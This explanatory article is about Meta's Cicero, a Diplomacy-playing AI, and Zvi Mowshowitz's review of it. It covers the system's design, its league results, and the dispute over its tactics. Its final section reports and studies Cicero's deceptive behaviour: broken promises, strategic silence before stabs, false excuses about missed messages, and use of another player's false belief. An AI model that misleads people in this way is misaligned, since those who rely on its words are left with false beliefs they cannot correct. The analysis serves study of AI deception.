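# Zvi Mowshowitz's Review of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI

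## The game, the trial and the review

Cicero is an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players bargain in private and then move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Meta announced it in November 2022. Earlier programs had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, where talking to an opponent gains nothing. Cicero had to write to people in plain English, get their help, and choose its moves based on their replies. Across 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. The same month, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a review, "On the Diplomacy AI", in which he accepted the result and argued that it came mostly from the conditions of play.

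### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in 1954 and published it five years later. On its page about Cicero, Meta AI likens the game to a mixture of the war game Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Each player runs one of the powers of 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 land and sea regions, and 34 of them are supply centers. Each center counts towards winning and lets its owner keep one unit, either an army or a fleet. Most powers start with three units. Twelve centers start without an owner, and players usually capture them in the first few moves. After that, a player can gain centers only by taking them from someone else.

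A game year has two movement turns, spring and fall. Before each one, the players talk privately in pairs. They can use these messages, called "press", to propose moves, pass on gossip about a third power, promise peace, or lie, and no rule makes them keep a promise. All seven players then write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. In winter, the players add or remove units to match the number of centers they hold.

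Diplomacy has no dice and every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) show how a supporting unit can break the tie, using an example with three units in France. Red orders a unit from Burgundy to Paris, and Blue orders one from Gascony to Paris. The two are equally strong, so neither moves. If a second Red unit, in Picardy, uses its turn to support the move from Burgundy, Red has two units against one and takes Paris.

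Both units in that example belong to Red, but a unit can also support another player's unit. A player with three or four units spread over several borders seldom has a spare one in the right place, so they usually have to ask a neighbour for support. The neighbour may agree and then order something else. If the neighbour attacks the player who trusted them, Diplomacy players call it a stab.

A player who reaches 18 of the 34 centers wins outright, but this is uncommon. More often the survivors agree to a draw, or the game ends on a date the organisers chose beforehand and a scoring rule divides the points. No-press or "gunboat" Diplomacy is the same game without messages. Before Cicero, programs had reached expert level at no-press Diplomacy but not at full-press Diplomacy, in which players converse freely.

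### Cicero

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why they did not train Cicero purely by the obvious method of having it play itself millions of times. An earlier agent of theirs had learned no-press Diplomacy that way. It was superhuman in the two-player version but did poorly in games with several people, because its habits did not fit what human allies expect. They therefore built Cicero around records of 125,261 human games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in all.

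The part of Cicero that writes messages is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which was small even for 2022. The team trained it first on text from the internet and then on the human Diplomacy messages. It bases each message on the conversation so far, the state of the board, and an "intent", the set of moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

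A second part, the planner, predicts what the other players will order and picks Cicero's own moves in response. Its predictions combine two considerations, what people tend to do in such a position after such a conversation, and what would pay. In the mathematics, the planner assumes that player *i* chooses a policy π*ᵢ* (a probability for each possible set of orders) so as to maximize

*uᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ · *D*ₖₗ(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*)

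The first term is the player's expected score, given the policies π₋*ᵢ* of everyone else. The second penalizes departures from τ*ᵢ*, the policy that a model of human play predicts from the board and the messages. The larger λ is, the more the planner's predictions follow people's habits rather than their interests.

In one example from the paper, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, the planner estimates an 85 percent chance that the English fleet withdraws, and Cicero pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, the planner estimates about a 90 percent chance of an attack, and Cicero keeps its armies on the coast. The planner runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the last plan of the turn.

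The remaining part is a set of filters that check each drafted message before it is sent. Some discard nonsense, one discards drafts that contradict the intent, and another, the value filter, discards drafts that would lower Cicero's expected score. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in the paper's technical appendix, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, that the nonsense filters alone discarded 53 percent of drafts in the tournament games.

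### The trial

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of a league on webDiplomacy.net. These were blitz games with five minutes for negotiation each turn, so a whole game fitted into two hours. Every game stopped at the end of 1908, after eight in-game years. Cicero played with 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game.

The league used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player who ends with *c* supply centers receives *c*² divided by the sum of the squares of all the players' centers. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the squares add up to 238. The leader receives 100/238, or 42 percent, and the player with 5 centers, half as many as the leader, receives 25/238, or between 10 and 11 percent, a quarter of the leader's score. Mowshowitz mistakenly describes the league as using rank scoring. The margins between players affect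 their scores a great deal, but the order of finish has no effect in itself.

On this measure Cicero averaged 25.8 percent, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 percent. The seven shares in each game add up to 100 percent, so a higher share for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. An even split would give each player 14.3 percent. Cicero averaged about 1.8 times that, a less flattering comparison but still a large margin to sustain over 40 games.

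Bakhtin and colleagues also report that Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. In the full table of scores in the appendix, Cicero came tenth of 83 by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, and leaving them out is fair because one good game is weak evidence of skill. Cicero was fourth among the 46 competitors with at least two games and second among the 19 with five or more, behind someone who averaged 35 percent over eleven games. Fourteen people averaged zero. The league was a mixed field of people who happened to enter, so the trial was a weaker test than a match against the best players in the world.

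Cicero won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants that was part of the league. Entrants could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them on the average of their best three. That rule favours people who play more games, and only six of the 21 played five or more, so the win is weaker evidence than the 40-game average.

Nobody told the players that a bot was in their game. The website said in general terms that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI agents, but the league games carried no such notice, and players could not see each other's usernames. Brown and colleagues say they kept the bot secret because they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about it to hunt for it and treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the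 agent in order to attack it. After the trial, the team told all the players about the bot and asked for consent to publish their conversations. No message in the 40 games suggested that a player had noticed it. One person wondered in a chat after a game whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the suspicion went no further.

### The review and what it rests on

Mowshowitz is an American writer whose Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, deals mostly with AI. Before that he played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, earning a place in its Hall of Fame, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He belongs to the rationalist community around the web forum LessWrong, where the review also appeared.

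Mowshowitz thought Cicero had managed to "get a handle on the basics of Diplomacy" under conditions that suited it. He attributed its success to the format of the games and to its avoiding some common and damaging human mistakes. He had a low opinion of its tactics and a lower one of its strategy. He expected it to do worse with longer negotiations, and did not expect it to do well at a world championship in its current form. He noted that Cicero was designed not to mislead on purpose but still broke its word freely. He thought the hardest part of the game, which he considers to be how to respond to a stab and how others expect you to respond, had not been addressed. He was surprised by how easy some things about Cicero were and how hard others were, but on balance the news changed his mind very little.

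Mowshowitz based most of his review on watching one game. In the 90-minute video *Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI* (Zijlstra, 2022), Markus Zijlstra plays Russia against six copies of Cicero, showing every message and adding spoken commentary. Zijlstra, known online as CaptainMeme, is an expert player. He also co-wrote the Cicero paper, a fact the review does not mention. One LessWrong reader thought Mowshowitz had mistaken him for Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who also worked on Cicero.

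The video is better evidence of how Cicero moves its pieces than a single game might suggest, because it shows six Ciceros playing sixteen movement turns. Mowshowitz said that he based his assessment on all of that play and not on any one decision. The video is much weaker evidence of why Cicero won in the league, where one hidden bot played against six people. Zijlstra, the only person in the video's game, knew that he was facing six bots. By Mowshowitz's account, he began partway through to ask himself what a bot would do, and played better for it. No opponent in the league knew enough to try that. Mowshowitz could watch how Cicero handled an informed expert, but he had no comparable view of how it handled the people it beat, and he drew on his own experience of online Diplomacy for that half of his argument.

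In the comments on Substack, a co-author of the Cicero paper who had come third in that year's North American championship challenged Mowshowitz's reading of the tactics. Mowshowitz replied that he could well be wrong about details. He wrote that he had played many games against people and simple bots, but only one in a tournament and none against experts.

He then revised the Substack version in several places to note the objections and point readers to the comments. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum post from the following month, includes some of the new text. He had first written that the strategic engine "is mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". In the revision, he changed "is" to "seemed to me to be" and added that he might be rusty or applying an unfair standard. Quotations from the review come from the LessWrong copy, which keeps the original wording, except where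 the revision is named.

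## Why Cicero won: talk, tactics or the format of the games

In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Mowshowitz attributed Cicero's score mainly to its talking to people in a way that human players seldom manage and to league rules that suited a machine. He gave tactics little of the credit, and thought most people's tactics were poor enough that a mediocre engine could keep up with them.

### Six conversations at once

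Mowshowitz says online Diplomacy rewards whoever talks most. A player has six possible partners and little time, so a long message explaining the sender's thinking is a sign that they want an alliance. Players who plan an attack tend to turn curt or stop writing, and an alert victim notices. Cicero could send detailed messages to all six rivals for the whole game, including the one it would attack next, which no human player can keep up.

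Brown and colleagues, who built Cicero, likewise found in the webDiplomacy records that the top 5 percent of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. A bot that copied the average player would have missed chances to coordinate, so the team added rules that made Cicero write more. In the first two years of a game, it tried to open every turn with a message to each rival. Throughout the game, it also tried to message a player whenever it planned for one of them to help the other or for both to attack the same opponent. Cicero ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine and used a seventh to keep its orders up to date.

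Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the trial, about eight a turn, or between one and two to each rival. That volume was not overwhelming, and Cicero received roughly as many messages as it sent. One item on Mowshowitz's list is also wrong. He thought Cicero did not warn its victims by falling silent, but Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it stopped writing to players once it had decided to stab them.

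### Rules that suited a machine

Five minutes gives a person very little time to think, plan and write to six other players. Mowshowitz assumed that Cicero was not under this time pressure, and he expected it to do worse against people in longer negotiations. But Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message, and its developers had to rework it for speed. Normally, any incoming message made it restart the draft it was working on, and in a blitz game messages can arrive faster than it can finish one. The team therefore made it restart a draft only when the player it was writing to sent another message.

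Cicero sometimes contradicted itself or its own plans, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of short turns was one reason these slips did not give it away as an AI. They propose longer negotiations as a harder test, because players then discuss their plans in more detail. One LessWrong reader guessed that the team had chosen blitz games because the language model could not have kept a longer conversation coherent.

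Opponents did not know which player was the bot, so they could not exploit its habits. They treated Cicero as cautiously as they would a person who might hold a grudge, so its failure to retaliate did it little harm. Each game was also separate, so breaking a promise in one did not damage Cicero's reputation in the next. Mowshowitz argued that people find it hard to play as if reputation didn't matter, even when the rules make it irrelevant.

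The fixed end in 1908 favors players who plan backwards from it. As the last turn approaches, guarding against future attacks matters less and seizing a center matters more, but many people notice this late. In the video, Zijlstra reacts to the approaching end only in 1907. Mowshowitz credited Cicero with adjusting in good time. A LessWrong reader doubted this after looking at the last movement turn of the same game, where Turkey had missed a chance to take Rumania and Germany a chance to take London. The reader thought France had missed something too. These look like plain errors, since caution could no longer help on a later turn. They come from a single turn, but Mowshowitz based his praise largely on the same game.

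His last item was rank scoring. He argued that under it, players should stab the leader and half-cooperate with people they are also fighting, which humans do badly and resent in others. The league scored by squares instead, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. If the players again hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the player with 5 scores 10.5 percent. If that player takes a center from the leader, the squares add up to 230 and the score rises to 36/230, or 15.7 percent. If the center comes from the player with 2, the squares add up to 246 and the score rises to 14.6 percent. Taking the center from the leader is better by only about one percentage point, and most of the gain comes from having a sixth center, whoever loses it.

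### The dispute over tactics

Mowshowitz's description of the engine as "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy" drew the sharpest reply. He had singled out the French bot in the video. In spring 1904, France moved a fleet to the Irish Sea and used its armies on the continent to fight for Belgium, which Germany held. Mowshowitz called this silly. He wanted France to use a fleet to carry, or "convoy", its army from Picardy to London or Wales.

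The co-author who answered Mowshowitz in the Substack comments was evidently Noam Brown. The commenter had mentioned a third-place finish in the North American championship, and *Tanya Gill Takes Dipcon* (Hood, 2022) puts Brown third. Brown wrote that expert players considered Cicero's tactics and strategy extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its messages. As for the move, France needs three armies at home against a hostile Germany. With a fleet in the Irish Sea, France could convoy an army into Liverpool the next turn, and England had no army at home to stop it.

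Mowshowitz did not change his mind. He calculated that a convoy would make capturing London almost certain and that France could also take Liverpool, gaining two supply centers. It could then build new armies in Paris and Marseilles before Germany did much harm. The only dangerous reply was a German move from Belgium to Picardy, which he gave about a 10 percent chance.

Brown then asked an unnamed Diplomacy expert, who thought the attack on Belgium was a good move, though not one to play every time. Unless the fleet in the North Sea interfered, France would retake Belgium and probably destroy the German army there. The convoy was also reasonable, but it did not guarantee London, because Germany could support an English unit into it. Taking Belgium was also better because it hurt France's main competitor. If England lost home centers, it would probably just disband units in Scandinavia, which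 did not threaten France.

This is enough to show that the move was not silly, but it is weak evidence of expert play, because the expert found merit in both plans and was picked by Brown, who had a stake in the answer. Mowshowitz did not say that he had been wrong about the move. He offered to play Meta's bots without messages and publish the moves, and Brown directed him to a two-player version on webDiplomacy. Mowshowitz seems instead to have played a few game years against six bots on the site, and he reported seeing the same patterns as in the video. Brown pointed out that the site's seven-player bot was a 2019 program from another lab, Mila, so that game is not evidence about Cicero.

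Another of his criticisms has a basis in Cicero's design. He thought it played the safe, natural-looking move too often. Cicero chooses the set of orders *a* that maximizes

*u*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is its expected score, τ(*a*) is the probability that a model of human play gives to those orders, and λ is 0.003. If people are ten times less likely to play one set of orders than another, Cicero will prefer the rarer set only if it adds more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the expected score. That is small beside an average score of 25.8 percent, but it tips close decisions towards habit, and an opponent who knows this can guess better.

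Brown had better evidence of the engine's strength than the Irish Sea example. Diplodocus, an earlier Meta bot for no-press Diplomacy with a closely related planning method, had come first in a 200-game tournament in January 2022. The players knew that every game included a bot, and the games had no fixed end date, so Diplodocus won without two of the advantages on Mowshowitz's list. Brown added that ending games in 1908 had hurt Cicero because it was good at endgames. Mowshowitz accepted that Cicero might be good at them, but said he had meant how knowing the end date affects play in the turns before it.

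Zijlstra, who played against Diplodocus, told Dharna and colleagues that it used strategies experienced players avoid. As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mostly fleets early on and concentrated on taking Scandinavia. Once, as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra, an expert, began to copy its habit of heading for easily defended regions when under attack, which suggests that the engine was not lousy at strategy.

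Cicero is a different program from Diplodocus, though, and Brown claimed only that the skill carries over to some extent. Brown and colleagues compared the two bots' methods of valuing a position. Among programs that chose their moves independently, the Diplodocus method scored 26 percent and the Cicero method 22 percent. Against six programs that coordinated their moves, the Diplodocus method scored 47 percent and the Cicero method 55 percent. Cicero's design sacrificed some strength at the silent game to suit a game in which players plan together.

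### A test with the bots announced

Nobody in the league had known about the bot. A blog post from the week of the announcement, *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), raised the question of what would happen if the trial were repeated with players who had been warned. (FAIR is the Meta research group that built Cicero.) Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran a similar trial for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game, and told them beforehand that they would face a bot. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after fourteen movement turns, or seven game years.

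Cicero won 20 of the 24. It also held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all the players had been equally skilled it would still have won about 14. If we treat each game as a separate draw at those odds, 20 or more wins would come up about once in a hundred tries. People even had some luck with the seats, since one of them played France, the easiest power, in 14 of the games. A comparison of final supply centers by power avoids the problem of unequal numbers:

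| Power | Cicero's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 |

Cicero did better than the human players with all seven powers, though only barely with Italy. The human figures are based on an average of about ten games per power, and only five for England, so the comparison for any single power means little.

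This is the most damaging result for Mowshowitz's explanation. He had tied Cicero's success to games in which bots were hidden and in the minority. Here the bots were in the majority, people knew to expect them and had twice as long to think, and Cicero still won most of the games. Some of his case still stands. Ten minutes is much shorter than a full-length negotiation, the games still stopped early, and an open call on forums does not attract a world championship field, although Wongkamjan and colleagues say that Cicero beat top players too. With three to five copies of Cicero on the board, the way they treated one another may also have contributed to its wins.

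The players got better at spotting the bots as a game went on. The researchers measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of bots the player caught. A perfect score is 1. The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end, and even first-time opponents reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human among people who know such bots exist.

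The rise in the F-score from 0.58 shows that players became more willing to call Cicero a bot, but not that they could reliably tell it from a person. In a game with three people, each of them faces four bots and two humans. A player who called all six opponents bots would catch every bot and be right four times out of six, for an F-score of 0.8. Mowshowitz expected Cicero to do worse once people could identify it. These players often suspected it and mostly lost anyway, though few had had time to learn its weaknesses.

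### What the messages added

If the planner was this strong, talk may have mattered less than Mowshowitz thought. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three randomly chosen powers could send messages and the other four could not. The three wrote ordinary English in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old human games in the other 60. Messages about moves worked best, adding about 0.2 supply centers compared with random ones, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so they may have made no difference. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

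But the listener in these games was always another Cicero, which checks what a player says against what that player stands to gain, so friendliness and persistence have little effect on it. Brown and colleagues had already found that the benefit of sending more messages depends on who receives them. One Cicero playing against six programs trained to imitate humans scored 32.0 percent, and 50.4 percent when it could send about four times as many messages. Against six other Ciceros, the same change raised its score only from 14.3 to 15.7 percent.

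The content of the messages had little effect on the imitators. Cicero did no worse against them with its nonsense filters switched off, because it then sent more messages. The imitators had learned from human games that frequent friendly messages go with friendly moves, which is close to Mowshowitz's theory of online Diplomacy. But the players in those games may have become friendly first and sent the messages afterwards, and a program that copies the pattern will respond to the messages either way. Real people probably fall somewhere between the imitators and Cicero, and we can't find out where from games among bots.

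Brown and colleagues measured the effect of talk more directly in the league games, by comparing Cicero's final orders each turn with those it would have given before anyone had spoken. They counted how often Cicero and another player matched a support order with the move it was meant for. Talk raised the count from 2.1 to 2.6 a game, compared with 3.5 for the people in the same games. On this measure Cicero did not surpass human communication, although Mowshowitz had written that in this format it was easy to imitate "and even surpass". Cicero still beat these players, so its lead must have come largely from choosing better moves.

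Cicero was also less persuasive than people. In the 24 games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues had the players enter their planned moves before each round of talk. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then ordered a suggested move that had not been in the plan. A program counted the successes, and about four in five of those it flagged were real. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1 percent of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9 percent.

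Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat, nearly twice as many as the 107 that people sent, so quantity may have made up for much of the difference. That fits Mowshowitz's point that a machine can keep more conversations going than a person can. His point about hidden identity may also matter, since people who suspect they are talking to a bot have a reason to ignore its suggestions, and nobody in the league had that reason. Wongkamjan and colleagues announced the bots in every game, so they could not separate distrust of bots from the quality of Cicero's messages.

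## Whether Cicero lied or betrayed

Mowshowitz wrote that Meta had programmed Cicero not to mislead people on purpose, but that "it will absolutely go back on its word". He thought this was closer to correct play than most players realize, but also a serious weakness at key moments, because anyone who knew about it could ask Cicero for its plans every turn. Both parts of his description of Cicero's behavior fit its design. But the design also allowed Cicero to leave people with false beliefs in ways Mowshowitz did not describe, and some critics have called it a liar.

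### How Cicero makes a promise and drops it

To teach the language model to match its words to an intent (the planned moves behind a message), Bakhtin and colleagues first had to label every human message in their data with one. The moves the two players went on to make were the obvious label but an unreliable one, because people lie and later messages change their plans. If someone had promised support and then attacked, that label would have taught the model to promise support when planning an attack.

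Meta's researchers trained a model to predict moves from conversations, leaving out turns on which a player had probably lied. They estimated how likely someone was to write a message like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and dropped the 5 percent of turns where this was most likely. To label a message, the model was given the conversation up to that point, plus an invented line from each player confirming the orders. In a test on 194 messages, its labels contained the moves under discussion 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the simplest version. A promise of support therefore usually got the label "support" even if the player later broke it, and Cicero's language model learned to write messages that matched the moves in their labels.

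During a game, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of moves for Cicero and for the recipient of its message. Cicero's moves are the orders it currently plans to play. For the recipient, the planner picks whichever move they might plausibly make that is best for Cicero. The planner does this only for the current turn, and to save time, a model that imitates people fills in the rest, up to the next movement turn. If Cicero writes that it will stay out of Galicia this spring, it is therefore reporting a plan, but the same statement about the fall reflects what a person in its place would probably do. A promise of lasting alliance isn't based on any plan.

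That plan can change after every message until the deadline, and Cicero keeps no record of its promises apart from the conversation itself. They affect the final choice only through the rule that also makes Cicero favor natural-looking moves, which maximizes *u*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*) with λ = 0.003. A promise raises τ(*a*), because people who have just promised a move usually make it. The expected score *u*(*a*) is on a scale where an outright win is worth 1 and the average player gets 1/7, or about 0.143. Suppose Cicero has promised a move, and the model gives that move a probability of 0.90 and a stab 0.01. Cicero will stab if

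*u*(stab) − *u*(promise) > 0.003 × ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 0.003 × ln 90 ≈ 0.0135

So a gain of about 1.35 percentage points is enough for the planner to break the promise. In the earlier scoring example, an extra center on the last turn was worth between four and five points to the player who had five centers. Even if the model assigned the stab a probability of one in ten thousand, the threshold would rise only to 2.7 points. The other restraint is that the planner compares only the 35 candidate sets of orders that are most likely for each player given the conversation, so a stab that seems very out of character may not be among them.

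A promise can also increase what a player gains by breaking it. If England trusts France and moves its fleets away, France gains more by attacking England. The planner can predict England's move and count the gain, but it does not count the loss of trust. Its estimates of *u* come from games without messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its words would affect a relationship over a whole game. Adam Lerer, one of the developers, said the team had abandoned deliberate deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. Cicero was just as bad at judging how much breaking a promise would hurt it, but the team left it free to do so.

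Cicero's messages also did not always match its current plan. Experts read unfiltered messages for 126 positions and judged 93 percent of the messages consistent with the plan. A filter then discarded any draft that noticeably lowered the probability that the move-prediction model assigned to Cicero's planned orders. Among 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues found 20 that contradicted the plan. The filter removed 13 of these, along with 24 percent of the other messages. At those rates, nearly 1 percent of the messages that passed would contradict the plan, or almost 50 of those that Cicero sent in the league. The estimate rests on only 20 cases, but it suggests that Cicero, which its makers fairly called "largely honest", might still misstate its plan about once a game.

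### Silence before a stab

An honest player who is planning an attack must be careful what they reveal. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where it makes no sense to announce that you will play Rock. They added the value filter to prevent such leaks. Cicero drafts eight messages. For each one, the planner predicts how the recipient would move after reading it and calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero plays its planned orders against those moves. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter removes the worst three and Cicero picks one of the others at random. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would remove drafts about 15 percent of the time.

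Zijlstra describes the effect in his account for Dharna and colleagues. When Cicero had decided to stab a player, or do something else the player would dislike, its draft messages truthfully described the plan. The filter rejected all of them, so Cicero sent nothing. It sometimes also went quiet when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

The published value filter could not have done this alone, since it removes only three drafts in eight. The other filters may have removed the rest, or Zijlstra may have simplified. Two other design features could also have kept Cicero quiet. The component that decides whether to message a player was trained on human games, in which, Mowshowitz says, people go quiet before a stab. It had no access to Cicero's plan, so it would have reproduced this habit only when the board or the conversation showed signs of a coming stab.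 And after the first two years, the extra rules that made Cicero talkative no longer covered players it planned only to attack.

Mowshowitz had seen one such silence himself. Early in the video, Austria fails to answer Russia for a whole turn. Zijlstra, playing Russia, fears a stab and moves into Galicia, which the two had agreed to leave empty. The resulting war nearly eliminates him. Mowshowitz called the silence "a rather painful bug", because a bot had no reason to stop talking whatever it was planning. Zijlstra later gave a reason, but he did not mention this turn, so applying it here is an inference. Mowshowitz also noted that a stab by Austria would have made little tactical sense then. Austria may have been planning something milder, or the message may have failed.

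If Zijlstra is right, asking Cicero about its plans every turn would work even better than Mowshowitz thought. Its answer would usually reveal its current plan, and silence would be a warning. But Cicero could change its plan after the next message, so the best time to ask would be just before the deadline.

Zijlstra also recalls that after going silent, Cicero would quite often open the next turn with an excuse like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", adding that it would otherwise have changed its orders. It did this mostly with players it was still working with. They often forgave the move as an honest mistake, and Cicero kept its gains and its ally, provided it did not use the excuse repeatedly on the same person.

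In the cases Zijlstra describes, the excuse was false. Cicero's planner takes incoming messages into account, and Cicero had stayed silent because its filters blocked the replies. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up the phrase from people, who often write something similar after failing to reply. An intent contains only moves, so it cannot keep Cicero truthful about why it didn't reply. The value filter may even have made the excuse more likely to be sent, since a draft that keeps an ally friendly tends to score well. Zijlstra doesn't say how often this happened and was writing years later, but as one of Cicero's developers he had little reason to invent a story that makes it look less honest.

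### The case against Cicero

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. On this definition, an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own, as long as its behavior follows a regular pattern that we would call deceptive in a person.

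They were responding partly to Mike Lewis, another Cicero developer, who had said in 2022 that the AI was designed to "never intentionally backstab". According to Lewis, its messages matched its plans at the time, though those plans sometimes changed.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a league game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise.

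The order of events does not quite rule that out. Cicero could have planned the attack, switched to defending England when England wrote, and switched back when it resumed talking to Germany. Each conversation ran on its own machine, so the two could also briefly use different plans. The promise may also have been one of the contradictions that the filter missed. The transcripts show what Cicero sent but not the intents behind it, so we cannot tell from them which of these happened.

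A later LessWrong post, *we need to talk about cicero*, goes through the exchange message by message and accepts that the plan could have changed each time, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. The post compares two people who let down a prospective flatmate. One has already signed for another flat and pretends otherwise to avoid an awkward conversation. The other agrees in good faith and then gets a job in another town. We forgive the second person more easily, but we expect them to tell the flatmate promptly.

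Cicero often failed to correct its promises when its plans changed, and this is a stronger objection than the claim of premeditation. Even if every promise is sincere when Cicero makes it, the plan may later turn against the recipient. An honest correction would then help the recipient defend themselves, so the value filter tends to remove it. The recipient goes on believing the old promise, and Cicero gains from the mistake. This can happen in any game, even if every message was true when Cicero sent it, and it fits the definition of deception that Park and colleagues use.

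In the North Sea case, Cicero also told Germany that England thought it had France's support. The language model's input includes all of Cicero's conversations, so the promise to England was part of the input when the model wrote this message. Even if the plan had changed by then, Cicero was using England's false belief to give Germany a reason to attack. It seems fair to call this "deception", although it remains unproven that it was "premeditated".

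Park and colleagues also describe plain betrayals. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another case, Cicero as Austria broke a non-aggression agreement with a human Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to stab it first. A change of plan explains both attacks well, and they are what Mowshowitz meant by going back on its word. The answer to Russia is harder to judge. The planner does predict what other players will do, so the reason could have been true. But Bakhtin and colleagues say that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its moves, so it may have just written what people usually say after a stab.

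Park and colleagues' best-known example doesn't involve moves in the game. Cicero went offline for ten minutes when its infrastructure failed, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, had made the exchange public in 2022. Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie that may have won the player's trust by making Cicero seem human.

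The statement was certainly false, but imitation explains it better than strategy. The training messages were full of chat about people's lives, and the language model often made up similar details. Bakhtin and colleagues knew about this and blocked about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but no list can cover everything a person might say about a missed turn. A true answer would also have exposed Cicero as a bot, and the people whose messages it had learned from never had to explain a server failure of their own. Still, the player came away with a false belief. Their definition requires a pattern, and this was a single reply, so the repeated excuse about unseen messages would have been a better example.

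Gwern, a writer Mowshowitz discusses in his review, suggested a less visible way for Cicero to deceive. Even if every message is honest, the planner may favor messages that lead to positions where Cicero would gain from a betrayal. This is plausible because Cicero suggests whichever of the other player's realistic moves is best for itself. An ally who accepts may leave a border open, and next turn the planner may rate an attack above keeping the alliance. Such deception would be hard to detect from transcripts, since a player who took an unexpected opportunity to attack would have sent the same messages.

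### Suspected lies and broken promises

Park and colleagues picked out striking cases and did not estimate how common they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to count lies in their 24 games with announced bots by having players mark each message they received as true or a lie. Players marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people (162 of 2,276).

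These figures measure how often players suspected a lie, and the players were bad at spotting lies. They also marked their own messages, and admitted to 45 lies to other people. The recipients caught only five of those, and the other 157 of their 162 accusations were against messages the sender had not marked as lies. There is no reason to think they judged Cicero any better, and they may have trusted it less because they suspected it was a bot.

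The researchers also used a program to find broken commitments, where a player said they would make a move and then did not. They counted these as deception even when the sender had only changed plans, because the listener had still relied on the promise. So this count includes the changes of mind that Lewis described.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
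| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often per message as they did to one another. But the program had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71, so only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten real cases. The two-to-one ratio would hold if the program made mistakes equally often with both kinds of sender, but some of the gap would disappear if it misclassified people's messages more often than Cicero's. With only 53 and 35 cases, a few errors could change the ratio noticeably.

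Cicero also wrote far more than people did, so it might have broken nearly as many promises to a player as a human opponent would have, though these would have been spread over more conversation.

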